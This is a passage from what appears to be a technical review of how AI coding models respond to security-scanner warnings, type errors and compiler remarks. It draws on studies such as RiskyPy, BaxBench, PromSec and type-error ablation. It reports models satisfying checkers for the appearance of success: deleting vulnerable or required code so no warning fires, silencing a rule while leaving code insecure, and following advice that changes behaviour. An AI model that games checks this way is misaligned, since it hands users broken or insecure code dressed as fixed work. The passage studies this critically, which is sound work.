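How the warning reaches the model also matters. DeepSeek removed the setting under Steering but mostly kept it under Comment, where its share of working programs didn't fall. The two strategies use the same scanner and message, but only Steering adds a recommended fix. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test the recommendations separately, so the warning's position in the prompt could also be the cause. Steering also makes the required line hard to keep, because the harness deletes it each time the model writes it, until the scanner is switched off.

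Models don't obey every warning. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes while running, which many RiskyPy tasks call for. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of 73 cases. This warning may be harder to clear by accident, since there is no harmless-looking substitute for fetching a page the user chose. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that developers should filter out conflicting warnings before they reach the model.

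Human developers tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore warnings. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft and found that high false-alarm rates lead people to stop using a checker. One developer wrote of their team's tool that "so many people ignore it". In *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, who named false alarms and badly presented warnings among the barriers to using such tools. Ignoring a false alarm leaves working code unchanged, but the habit of ignoring warnings also leaves real faults in place. Both studies rely mainly on what developers reported, so neither shows how often people break code by obeying a false alarm.

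### Where the same feedback helped

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The table compares this result with those for the other strategies and for Qwen2.5-72B. It also gives the number of output tokens (the units of text a model produces) relative to the baseline.

| Strategy | DeepSeek: working | DeepSeek: working and secure | DeepSeek: cost | Qwen2.5-72B: working | Qwen2.5-72B: working and secure |
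|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1.0× | 82.6% | 34.7% |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× | 71.7% | 35.2% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 62.6% | 30.6% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 52.1% | 30.6% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 61.6% | 8.5× | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 58.0% | 25.6% |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 24.1× | 35.2% | 11.4% |

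Every strategy reduced the number of working programs for both models. Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine still helped DeepSeek because they made more programs secure than they broke. DeepSeek also had plenty of room to improve, since only 52.5% of its programs were already working and secure. At that level, revision helps if the repair rate is more than about 1.1 times the regression rate. The strongest models in Kadam's experiment needed a ratio of 25.

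Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any scanner, only a point below Steering, so much of the improvement may come from getting the model to address security at all. Steering's main advantage was using less than a tenth as many tokens. But it took almost ten times as long as the baseline, and slightly longer than FDSP, because it ran Semgrep after every line and restarted the model.

Lunghi and colleagues didn't try a simpler control, which is a sentence in the prompt asking for secure code. Vero and colleagues tried it with 11 older models. Without the request, 46% of the working calculator servers let an attacker inject code. That fell to 23% with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and to 4% when the prompt listed the weaknesses that could apply to the task. Those lists came from the people who wrote the attacks, so an ordinary user couldn't easily supply them, but the results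 show that a model can use security advice that doesn't come from a scanner.

Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any strategy on any benchmark. For Qwen2.5-72B on RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of secure programs from 42.0% to 56.6%, but it broke so many programs that the share that both worked and were secure fell by four percentage points.

### Simple substitutions and difficult rewrites

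Lunghi and colleagues also scored Steering rule by rule. Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted a model, and six of those account for nearly all the cases. The net effect in the table is the share of cases in which Steering made a working but insecure program secure, minus the share in which it broke the program. The number of cases is in brackets.

| What the rule flags | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek |
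|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | −6.1 (33) | +3.0 (99) | +28.3 (99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | −31.6 (19) | −33.3 (63) | +63.6 (33) |
| `pickle`, a format for saving objects | −50.0 (6) | −21.4 (14) | +41.7 (12) |
| Commands run through a shell | −27.8 (18) | −4.2 (48) | −2.2 (45) |
| Requests to computed web addresses | none | none | −4.1 (73) |
| A Flask server on 0.0.0.0 | −25.9 (27) | −15.9 (82) | −23.1 (78) |

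The model can usually fix the XML warning by changing only an import, because the package `defusedxml` provides safer versions of the standard parsers. The XML rule is the only one with a positive net effect for more than one model.

Replacing `eval` takes more work. A calculator can use it to compute whatever expression the user types, but `eval` will also run a command if the user types one. In Vero and colleagues' example of a safer calculator, the program parses the expression into a tree and handles each arithmetic operator separately, which takes more than 40 lines. If a model deletes the call to `eval` without writing this replacement, the calculator stops working. Removing a shell from a program poses a similar problem, because the program then has to handle pipes and wildcards itself.

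A rule's severity didn't predict whether it would help. Semgrep rates both the XML rule and the shell rule as errors, its more serious category here, but the shell rule had a negative net effect for all three models.

Qwen2.5-72B did about as badly on `eval` as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B despite having five times as many parameters, so increasing size within one model family doesn't seem to solve the problem. DeepSeek was the only model that did well, but it is newer, larger and from another developer, so the study can't show which of these differences matters.

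### Broken programs labelled "Did nothing"

The per-rule figures depend on how Lunghi and colleagues label each case. They go through the following list and use the first label that fits:

1. **Did nothing:** the rule still matches the code, or the baseline program was already secure.
2. **Broke:** the baseline program worked and the new one doesn't.
3. **Already broken:** the baseline program didn't work.
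4. **Silenced:** the rule no longer matches and the program works, but it is still insecure.
5. **Solved:** the rule no longer matches, and the program works and is secure.

The paper describes the Broke rate as an upper bound, because a program that several rules interrupted counts once for each rule, even if only one fix broke it. But the order in which the labels are applied lowers the rate by more than this raises it. If the baseline program was working and secure, and Steering broke it, the case counts as "Did nothing". The warning was a false alarm for these programs, so the Broke rate leaves out the damage that false alarms do.

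For the Flask rule, models removed the required address in 79 cases with a working baseline, but only 38 of these are labelled "Broke". The rule has no "Solved" or "Silenced" cases, so the other 41 must be labelled "Did nothing".

The overall results confirm the undercount. Under Steering, DeepSeek's working programs on BaxBench fell from 166 to about 121, a net loss of 45. The Flask rule accounts for only 18 Broke cases. On RiskyPy, working programs fell from 211 to about 180, a net loss of 31, with about 14 Broke cases.

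This makes DeepSeek's lead over the Qwen models much smaller. According to the labels, Steering on RiskyPy broke 5.5% of DeepSeek's cases, 16.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 21.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's, but the number of working programs fell by about 15%, 24% and 21%, respectively. DeepSeek's clearest advantage was in making insecure programs secure, which it did in 25.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% and 1.5% for the Qwen models.

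DeepSeek's result for `eval` stays positive after this correction. Only six of its 33 cases are labelled "Did nothing", so even if Steering broke the program in all six, the net effect would be about +45. Qwen2.5-72B's small gain on the XML rule is less certain. It comes from nine Solved cases and six Broke cases, with 65 more labelled "Did nothing". If Steering broke the program in four of those 65, the net effect would be negative.

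### Scoring with the checker that gave the advice

RiskyPy also shows that the scanner that guides the model is a misleading measure of success. Lunghi and colleagues compared each of the four strategies that pass warnings to the model (Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP) with the baseline for each model, which makes 12 comparisons. They first counted the programs that worked and had no warning from Semgrep or Bandit. By this measure, all 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement, of 12.3 to 48.4 points.

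They then counted the programs that worked and that GPT-5.1 judged secure. Of the 12 results, seven were below the baseline and only two were significant improvements, both for DeepSeek. FDSP with Semgrep, for example, improved Qwen2.5-72B's score by 29.7 points according to the scanners but lowered it by 4.6 points according to the independent judge.

False alarms explain much of the gap. Of DeepSeek's baseline programs, 52.5% were working and secure, but only 10.0% worked without a warning. The scanners therefore greatly underestimate the baseline, and a model can raise its score by changing code that was already safe. Some fixes also remove the pattern that the rule matches but leave the program insecure, as happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of Steering's cases on RiskyPy.

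The original evaluation of FDSP shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* reports notable improvements when the programs are scored with Bandit, which also supplied the feedback, but only modest gains when they are scored with CodeQL. CodeQL is a more independent measure, but it is also a static checker and can share some of Bandit's errors.

### A second look at PromSec

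PromSec relies most heavily on a scanner, because its objective is to reduce the number of Bandit findings. *PromSec* used 20 specially designed code bases to test whether programs still worked. It reports that the method removed the targeted weaknesses from all 20 and preserved functionality better than the alternatives.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, which come with unit tests, and checked security with the scanners Bandit, CodeQL and Bearer. The table shows the results with and without PromSec.

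| Model and measure | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: no warning from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: passes all tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: passes, with no warning from any scanner | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o: no warning from Bandit | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o: passes all tests | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o: passes, with no warning from any scanner | 37.7% | 35.6% |

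With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the default model in the original evaluation, PromSec reduced Bandit's warnings but broke so many programs that fewer were both working and free of warnings. With GPT-4o, Pass@1 fell by 14 points and Bandit's warnings didn't decrease. Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own version of PromSec's neural network because the published code didn't include a trained one. Their most extreme result was for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy, where GPT-5.1 judged 68.5% of the programs secure but only 1.4% worked.

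Dai and colleagues also found that PromSec, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, turned 63 working but insecure programs into broken ones that triggered no warnings. In 58 of them, it had removed the code related to the weakness. The other five contained code unrelated to the task.

Scanner feedback is probably not the only reason for these deletions. Dai and colleagues tested three other security methods on the same model, two that retrain it and one that changes how it picks each word. None gives the model scanner feedback as it works, yet removed code accounts for 60% to 75% of the corresponding failures. PromSec also broke about 70% of the working programs that had no security warnings to begin with, so that damage must come from the rewriting itself.

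Even the combined measure in the table probably overstates how well all of these methods perform. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of programs by hand and found 21 with a vulnerability. Bearer missed 12 of them, Bandit missed 18 and CodeQL missed 19. Language models used as judges made the opposite error of flagging sound programs. Llama 3.3 70B flagged every program in the sample, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged 18 of the 21 sound ones.

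## Why do agents misread error messages?

The models that broke BaxBench's servers were responding to an accurate description of the code, but acting on it conflicted with the task. An agent can also respond to a message about a real fault by changing the wrong code. *FLARE* (2026), a method for supervising coding agents step by step, lists misreading a tool's output and taking an ineffective action as a separate failure type.

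Agents repair errors best when the message identifies the problem. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had access to a compiler. Syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references by 87%, and the messages for both kinds of error clearly identified the faulty line.

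Some errors remain in an agent's final patch because the agent never saw a message about them, not because it misread one. *Trellis* (2026) measured how often agents using three open-weight models introduced compiler errors. Among attempts that produced a final patch, 24% to 37% introduced at least one, and 30% to 74% of those still had errors at the end. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had never compiled at least one of the broken files, so it had no compiler message for that file.

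A successful repair doesn't prove that the model understood the error message. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) found that a diagnosis can lead to a working repair even when part of the explanation is false. The most informative experiments therefore give the model the same faulty program with different error messages and count the successful repairs.

### Why a type error can point to the wrong line

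Type checkers for languages such as OCaml and Haskell can infer types that the programmer hasn't written down. The checker collects constraints from how the code uses each value and combines them. If two constraints contradict each other, it reports where it found the contradiction, which may be far from the mistake.

In this invented example, the mistake is the pair of square brackets on line 1, which turns a number into a list:

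```
1   fun price_with_tax(net, tax): [net + tax]
...
40  fun invoice(net, tax, postage): price_with_tax(net, tax) + postage
```

Suppose a function on line 1 should return a number but returns a list of numbers, and its return type isn't declared. The type checker infers that the function returns a list, so it reports an error only on line 40, where the result is used in an addition that needs a number. An agent that trusts this location might change line 40 to take the first item of the list. That clears the error but leaves line 1 wrong for any other code that calls the function. If line 1 had declared that the function returns a number, the checker would have reported the error on line 1.

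Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether longer messages help agents with this problem. They used Shplait, a small teaching language with type inference. One of their programs implements an AVL tree, a kind of search tree that keeps itself balanced. This function should list the tree's keys in order:

```
83  fun avl_inorder(t):
84    match t
85    | avl_empty(): []
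86    | avl_node(k, _v, _h, l, r):
87        cons(avl_inorder(l), cons(k, avl_inorder(r)))
```

The first `cons` on line 87 should be `append`. `append` joins two lists, while `cons` puts a single item at the front of a list. The contradiction arises like this:

1. The tree's declaration on line 6 makes every key an integer, so `k` is an `Int`.
2. The inner `cons` puts `k` at the front of `avl_inorder(r)`, so `avl_inorder` must return a list of integers, or `Listof(Int)`. The inner `cons` returns one too.
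3. The outer `cons` treats the list `avl_inorder(l)` as a single item. Its second argument must therefore be a list of lists of integers.
4. But the second argument is the list of integers from step 2. The two types match only if `Int` is the same type as `Listof(Int)`, which is impossible.

The checker reports "Int vs. Listof(Int)". All four steps contribute to the contradiction, and the types alone don't show which step is wrong. Declaring the keys differently might be the right fix in another program.

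In this case the checker's standard message gives the exact location of the mistake, line 87, column 6. The reported lines included the mistake in 39 of the experiment's 60 faulty programs. In the other 21, they were off by one line in five cases and by 44 lines in the worst case.

### Four levels of detail

Krishnamurthi and Flatt started with ten working programs of 54 to 113 lines, such as a parser, a compression algorithm and a shortest-path search. They made six faulty versions of each by changing one expression. The functions have no type annotations, so the checker has to infer all the types, which makes misplaced errors more likely.

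Each faulty program also fails at least five tests. Krishnamurthi and Flatt added this requirement after an early version of the study gave absurd results. Some mistakes were in code that no test ran, so the agent could replace the faulty expression with anything of the right type and pass.

The agent was Aider, an open-source coding tool, running qwen2.5-coder:14b. It worked on each program at four levels of detail:

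- **Tests only:** the type checker is off, and the agent sees the failing tests with their actual and expected results.
- **Types only:** the agent sees the two conflicting types.
- **One location:** the agent also sees where the checker found the conflict, as in most languages of this family.
- **All locations:** the agent sees every expression that the checker was still tracking when it found the conflict. For the AVL example that makes nine locations, including the declaration of the key.

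A bug sometimes added a location to the types-only message, and the one-location message then had two. At the three levels with type messages, the agent also saw any failing tests once its code passed the type checker. The prompt included a warning that the bug in the code might not be at the reported location.

Each of the 60 programs was run ten times at each of four levels, for a total of 2,400 trials. Krishnamurthi and Flatt later repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, first on the same programs and then on copies in which meaningless two-letter names replaced all the original names. The table shows the share of trials that ended with a program passing every check.

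| Feedback | qwen2.5-coder:14b | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Types only | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| One location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| All locations | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

For qwen2.5-coder:14b, each added level of detail in the error message raised the success rate. When the model succeeded, it usually did so with its first edit, so more detailed messages seem to improve the first attempt rather than help the model recover from a bad one.

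Krishnamurthi and Flatt report that chance would almost never produce such a consistent trend (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸). But their test treats the ten runs on each of the 60 programs as independent evidence, and counting programs instead gives a more cautious result. When the type message gave all locations, the model repaired 35 programs more often than with test results alone and 13 less often, a split that chance would rarely produce. Compared with an ordinary type error, which gives one location, it repaired 25 programs more often and 17 less often, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. In this experiment, giving all locations is clearly better than giving test results alone, but its advantage over an ordinary type error is less certain.

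### When a fuller message did worse

On some programs, adding detail turned near-certain success into near-certain failure. The table shows how many of ten attempts by qwen2.5-coder:14b succeeded.

| Program | Tests only | Types only | One location | All locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVL tree: `cons` instead of `append` | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| AVL tree: subtracts from a tree, not its height | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
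| Polynomial arithmetic, fault 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Shortest paths, fault 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Priority queue, fault 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Compression, fault 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Functional queue, fault 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the clearest example, the model fixed a faulty `cons` every time when the message gave that one location. The fullest message lists the same location third among nine, most of which are correct code, and with it the model fixed the program only twice. The test results were more useful than the fullest message, probably because they show directly that a list that should be `[5]` comes out as `[[], 5]`.

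Adding even a single location to an error message can make the model less likely to succeed. In the second row, the program should subtract the height of one subtree from the height of another, but one call to the height function is missing. When told only that a tree conflicted with a number, the model succeeded nine times. When also given one location, it succeeded once. When the missing call was on the other side of the minus sign, adding the location reduced successes from ten to two.

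Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no obvious link between the success rate and the distance from the reported line to the mistake, but they did not test for one formally, so the experiment doesn't establish that wrong line locations caused these failures. They also don't analyse the individual reversals. The functional queue shows the opposite pattern. The fullest message led to a repair every time and the two shorter type messages never did, so shortening every message would not be a safe remedy.

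Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired over 92% of the original programs at every feedback level, so the message could make little difference. Claude models had also written the programs and their faults, supervised by one of the researchers. Renaming everything made the task much harder, and the tersest type message then led to 324 repairs in 600 trials, fewer than the 377 without a type checker.

One likely reason is that failing tests contain information about what the program is for. Renaming removes most of those clues from the code, and a message that two types conflict doesn't restore them. In one printed response, Claude recognised renamed code as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, noticed from the failing tests that a function returned numbers instead of true or false, and located the bug. An agent that gets a type error instead doesn't see the test results until its code passes the type checker.

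Renaming lowered Haiku's success rate by 26 to 39 points, depending on the level. Success rates for any two messages differed by at most about 16 points. Good names in the code may therefore help an agent interpret an error more than a better message would.

### Does code that type-checks work?

Programmers who like typed languages often say that once a program passes the type checker, it probably works. Krishnamurthi and Flatt counted 872 trials in which qwen2.5-coder:14b ended with code that passed the type checker. In 854 of them, or 97.9%, the code also passed every test.

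They warn that their programs make this figure high. They made each one by changing a single expression in a working program, so an agent that restores that expression fixes the only bug, and the program passes both the type checker and the tests. In ordinary work, a program may have several bugs at once, some of which don't affect its types. For example, the raffle function in the introduction would pass the type checker if it returned the winner's position as text, but it still wouldn't return a name.

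The trial procedure raises the 97.9% figure further. If the agent's code passed the type checker but failed a test, the agent saw the failure and could try again, so the figure measures code after test feedback rather than the first version that passed the type checker.

The count also seems to leave out many failures. It includes 18 trials that passed the type checker but failed tests, the same number that ran out of time in that state. Aider ended about 900 other unsuccessful trials early, mostly because the model had used up its retries. If some of those also passed the type checker but failed tests, the true share is lower than 97.9%.

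### Compiler remarks about slow loops

Compilers also produce messages about code that is correct but slow. Many processors can apply one operation to several numbers at once, and a compiler will convert a loop to use this feature if it can show that the result won't change. This is called vectorisation. When the compiler can't do it, it can output a remark that explains why. Here is a loop that Clang, a widely used C compiler, leaves unconverted:

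```
for (int i = 0; i < LEN_1D - 1; i++) {
    a[i] *= c[i];
    b[i] += a[i + 1] * d[i];
}
```

Each pass reads `a[i + 1]` just before the next pass overwrites it. If the processor updated eight elements of `a` first and then did the eight additions, most of the additions would use the new values instead of the old ones. Programmers call this a write-after-read dependence. Copying `a[i + 1]` into a temporary variable before the first statement solves the problem.

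In *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to rewrite 151 benchmark loops so that the compiler could vectorise them. They used Clang and Intel's compiler, with and without remarks, and ran 100 trials per loop at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are). A rewrite succeeded if the compiler vectorised the loop and tests found no change in its results.

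At the middle temperature, remarks roughly tripled the success rate, from 0.80% to 2.68% with Clang and from 2.38% to 6.95% with Intel's compiler, but the model still failed on more than nine attempts in ten. The effect depended heavily on the remark. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for some of them.

| Remark | Low temperature | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
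| Intel: output dependence | +11.00 | +26.00 | +10.00 |
| Intel: anti dependence | +5.50 | +15.50 | +5.50 |
| Clang: UnsafeDependency | −0.08 | +4.50 | +6.25 |
| Clang: NonReductionValue | 0.00 | +1.00 | +1.23 |
| Clang: ArrayBounds | +7.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |
| Clang: Libcall/Instr | 0.00 | −2.50 | −1.00 |
| Hand-written: write-after-read | +45.00 | +40.80 | +35.20 |
| Hand-written: read-after-write | 0.00 | +50.00 | +59.00 |
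| Hand-written: write-after-write | 0.00 | +9.00 | +7.00 |

Deo and colleagues wrote the last three remarks themselves to replace Clang's vague message about "unsafe dependent memory operations". Their version gives the line and column of each of the two conflicting array accesses and names the kind of dependence. The printed example also suggests storing the value in a temporary variable. These remarks produced by far the largest gains, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of describing the problem precisely from the effect of suggesting a solution.

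Deo and colleagues also conclude that vague remarks do harm, and their main example is NonReductionValue. They found that the model often broke the program's logic while trying to satisfy this remark, yet its overall effect in their table is zero or slightly positive. The remarks with negative effects are ArrayBounds and Libcall/Instr, with losses of three points or less. The ArrayBounds figures could come from a single loop, in which case the worst result would mean three fewer successes in 100 trials.

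The example and the table can both be accurate. A loop that stays slow and a loop that gives wrong results both count as failures, so a remark could turn many harmless failures into broken programs without changing the success rate. The published results don't count broken programs separately, so we can't tell whether this happened.

### How a vague remark misleads

Deo (2026), in *How the Temperature Sweep Can Help Design Compiler Diagnostics*, repeated the Clang experiment with a newer and larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on the 62 loops that Clang can't vectorise unaided. Remarks raised the success rate from 5.48% to 15.15%. They helped on 10 loops, hurt on 4 and made no difference on 48. Two of the four losses involved NonReductionValue, and Deo shows how it misleads the model on this loop:

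```
im1 = LEN_1D - 1;
for (int i = 0; i < LEN_1D; i++) {
    a[i] = (b[i] + b[im1]) * (float).5;
    im1 = i;
}
```

The variable `im1` holds the previous array index, starting with the last one. Clang doesn't recognise this pattern. A good solution would replace the variable with a formula, `(LEN_1D + i - 1) % LEN_1D`. But Clang's remark reads "value that could not be identified as reduction is used outside the loop". A reduction combines many values into one, as a sum does. This loop doesn't need a reduction, the function never uses `im1` after the loop, and `im1` doesn't appear in the remark. In response, the model tried to build a reduction or added an instruction for the compiler to vectorise the loop anyway.

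A remark can also contain bad advice. Clang's remark about unsafe memory operations recommends a compiler instruction for splitting the loop in two. Deo tried the instruction on the benchmark, and it worked on none of the loops. At the low temperature, this remark lowered the success rate by 1.3 points. Deo then rewrote the remark to drop the recommendation, name the kind of dependence and suggest splitting the loop by hand. The new remark raised the success rate by 14.1 points.

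Models follow this sort of advice closely. Another Clang remark recommends an instruction that lets the compiler reorder additions, and in all 100 trials that Deo describes, the model inserted it. The compiler then vectorises the loop, but reordering can slightly change the rounding of a sum, and the prompt had asked for exactly the same behaviour. More capable models might be no less likely to follow such advice. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a study of errors from the servers that connect agents to outside tools, cites evidence that larger models are more easily influenced by harmless sentences that resemble instructions.

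### Can models do the analysis themselves?

A model could trace an error reported in the wrong place back to its cause if it could reproduce the checker's analysis. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (Su and McMillan, 2025) found little sign of this ability in GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Su and McMillan asked the models for call graphs (which functions call which) and data flows (how a value moves through a program), and compared the answers with the output of standard analysis tools for Java and C.

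Between 11% and 37% of the calls the models listed were correct, depending on the language and the prompt. For data flows, the figure was between 0.5% and 14%. Asking the models to think step by step didn't reliably help.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. Su and McMillan used simple prompts, tested no models trained to reason at length, and required answers in a specialised format. After training on examples, the older CodeLlama listed Java calls with 94% accuracy, which suggests that much of the difficulty was learning what the task required. But this training didn't make CodeLlama better at writing code, so the ability to produce a call graph may not carry over to other work.

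Newer models do much better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, asked ten models for the call graphs of 2,129 real programs. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of listed calls that are correct with the share of actual calls the model found. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model in the first compiler experiment, scored 27.1%.

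Even the higher score understates Claude's ability at static analysis, because Li and colleagues counted a call as correct only if it happened when the program ran. Some of Claude's "errors" were calls in a branch that the test input didn't reach, which a static checker would normally report too.

Type inference is the closest test to reading a type error. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 188 functions from Haskell's standard library, along with the types of everything each function uses, and asked for the function's own type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.4% right. With meaningful names replaced by labels such as `f1` and `T1`, its score fell to 55.9%, the highest of any model tested. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 61.2% to 21.3%.

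Each function's logic was the same in both versions, so the models must have relied heavily on names, or on having seen this well-known library in training. That fits Haiku's drop on renamed code and suggests that a model is most likely to misread a type error in unfamiliar code with uninformative names, where it has to follow the types themselves.

For simple programs, understanding the code may no longer be the main problem. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, checked the reasoning of the model deepseek-chat as it predicted the output of short Python programs. None of the model's 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong. Its few mistakes were about values during a particular run, such as the length of a list.

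Liu and Gao studied how models use an analyser's findings when they look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions. In a first trial with 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without the findings and 11 with them. When the findings came as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it tended to declare a function safe once it had worked through the list. In several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement in favour of a note from the analyser.

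The main study covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations. Accurate notes barely improved accuracy. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

Liu and Gao's false alarms were claims about the code that a model could disprove by reading it. The warning about the Flask server was true, and a model could see that it should be ignored only by comparing it with the task. This difference may explain why Liu and Gao's result seems to contradict the BaxBench results, where models obeyed unhelpful security warnings nearly every time.

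## How do type annotations added to satisfy a checker introduce new errors?

Python mostly ignores type annotations when it runs a program, but some libraries read them at run time, so an annotation that a coding agent adds to satisfy a checker can change what the code does. Annotations can also do harm without any run-time effect. A wrong one gives the checker false information about all the code that uses the annotated function, and a type such as `Any` can clear a warning without fixing its cause.

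### Annotations that change a class

A dataclass is a Python class for storing data. The programmer lists its variables, and the `@dataclass` decorator writes the routine methods, including the constructor, which creates an object from the values passed to it. According to Python's *dataclasses*, the decorator treats a class variable as a field if it has a type annotation. Each field becomes a constructor parameter, in the order the fields appear. The decorator skips variables without annotations, which all objects of the class share.

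With two exceptions, the decorator doesn't check which type an annotation names. Changing an annotation from `str` to `int` therefore doesn't affect the constructor, but annotating a previously unannotated variable does. One exception is `ClassVar`, which marks a variable as shared and keeps it out of the constructor.

Here is a constructed example:

```
@dataclass
class Basket:
    owner: str
    items = []
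```

Mypy can't tell what the empty list will contain, so it reports `Need type annotation for "items"` and adds the hint `items: list[<type>] = ...`. An agent follows the hint:

```
    items: list[str] = []
```

The warning disappears, but the program now fails as soon as it imports the class. The annotation turns `items` into a field whose default is a list. Every basket created without its own list would share that list, which is a common source of bugs, so `@dataclass` raises a `ValueError`.

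There are two ways to repair the class. `items: ClassVar[list[str]] = []` keeps the original behaviour, in which all baskets share one list. `items: list[str] = field(default_factory=list)` gives each basket its own list, which is probably what a shop needs, but it also adds a constructor parameter and removes `Basket.items`, so code that reads the shared list through that attribute will fail. The warning doesn't help an agent choose between them. mypy's *Class basics* describes `ClassVar` as having no effect on how Python runs, which is true of ordinary classes but not of dataclasses.

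The next constructed example is harder to notice because nothing crashes:

```
@dataclass
class Download:
    file: str
    retries = 3
    timeout: int = 30

Download("report.pdf", 60)
```

Mypy works out for itself that `retries` is an integer, but an agent might still annotate it to increase type coverage or to satisfy a linter. Astral's *implicit-class-var-in-dataclass (RUF045)* describes an experimental Ruff rule that flags this kind of line. The rule's documentation recommends `ClassVar[int]`, which is safe here. The simpler `retries: int = 3` also satisfies the rule, but it inserts a parameter before `timeout`:

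| | `retries = 3` | `retries: int = 3` |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor parameters | file, timeout | file, retries, timeout |
| Retries after the call above | 3 | 60 |
| Timeout after the call above | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

Both values are integers, so the code passes the type checker. It fails silently only because the call passes 60 by position and `timeout` has a default. A call with `timeout=60` would still work. If `timeout` had no default, Python would raise a `TypeError` on import, because a field without a default can't follow one with a default.

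A second checker can catch the mistake in `Basket`. Astral's *mutable-dataclass-default (RUF008)* describes a Ruff rule against list defaults in dataclasses. But no such rule can flag the new version of `Download`, because a programmer who wanted to make the number of retries adjustable would write exactly the same code.

In attrs, a library similar to dataclasses, annotating one variable can change the status of another. attrs' *Type Annotations* gives an example with these two lines:

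```
a_number = field(default=42)
another_number: int = 23
```

Because `a_number` has no annotation, attrs ignores `another_number`, and the constructor accepts only one value. If an agent annotates `a_number`, the constructor accepts both.

### Annotations that filter data

Pydantic, a validation library, checks incoming data against a program's annotations. In an example from Pydantic's documentation, a class declares `age: int`, and creating an object without an age raises a validation error. If some customer records have no age, an agent that adds this annotation makes the program reject them.

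FastAPI, a framework for web servers, uses Pydantic to process what a function returns. FastAPI's *Response Model* explains that the framework checks the returned data against the function's return type, responds with a server error if they don't match, and removes any data that the type doesn't include. Its documentation uses a function that registers a user and returns the same object. The class `UserIn` has all the fields of `BaseUser` plus a password, so a type checker accepts either annotation:

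```
async def create_user(user: UserIn) -> BaseUser:  # omits the password
async def create_user(user: UserIn) -> UserIn:    # sends the password
```

The second annotation is more precise, so an agent improving a project's types could easily prefer it. The server would then include users' passwords in its responses.

FastAPI also fails on some correct annotations. If a function returns either a web response or a dictionary, `-> Response | dict` is accurate and satisfies mypy, but FastAPI can't turn this combination into a validation rule. The programmer has to switch off the validation with `response_model=None`.

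### How one wrong annotation spreads

Type checkers examine annotated functions more strictly than unannotated ones, so a new annotation can produce warnings in unchanged code. If an agent declares that a function returns a list of integers when it returns text, the checker flags correct code that handles the result as text, and the agent may then change that code instead of fixing the annotation.

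*Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Click, a Python library for command-line programs. One function passes its parameter `opt` to another function, which calls it `config`. An earlier inference tool found this connection but chose the wrong type for `config`, so it also got `opt` wrong.

Sun and colleagues built a system called PyTIR to stop such errors from spreading. It starts with the code that depends on the least other code and uses DeepSeek-V3 to write the annotations. After each round it runs mypy, and when two annotations conflict, it searches for a type that resolves the conflict. If it finds none, it uses `Any`. They tested PyTIR on 12 popular Python projects after removing the developers' own annotations:

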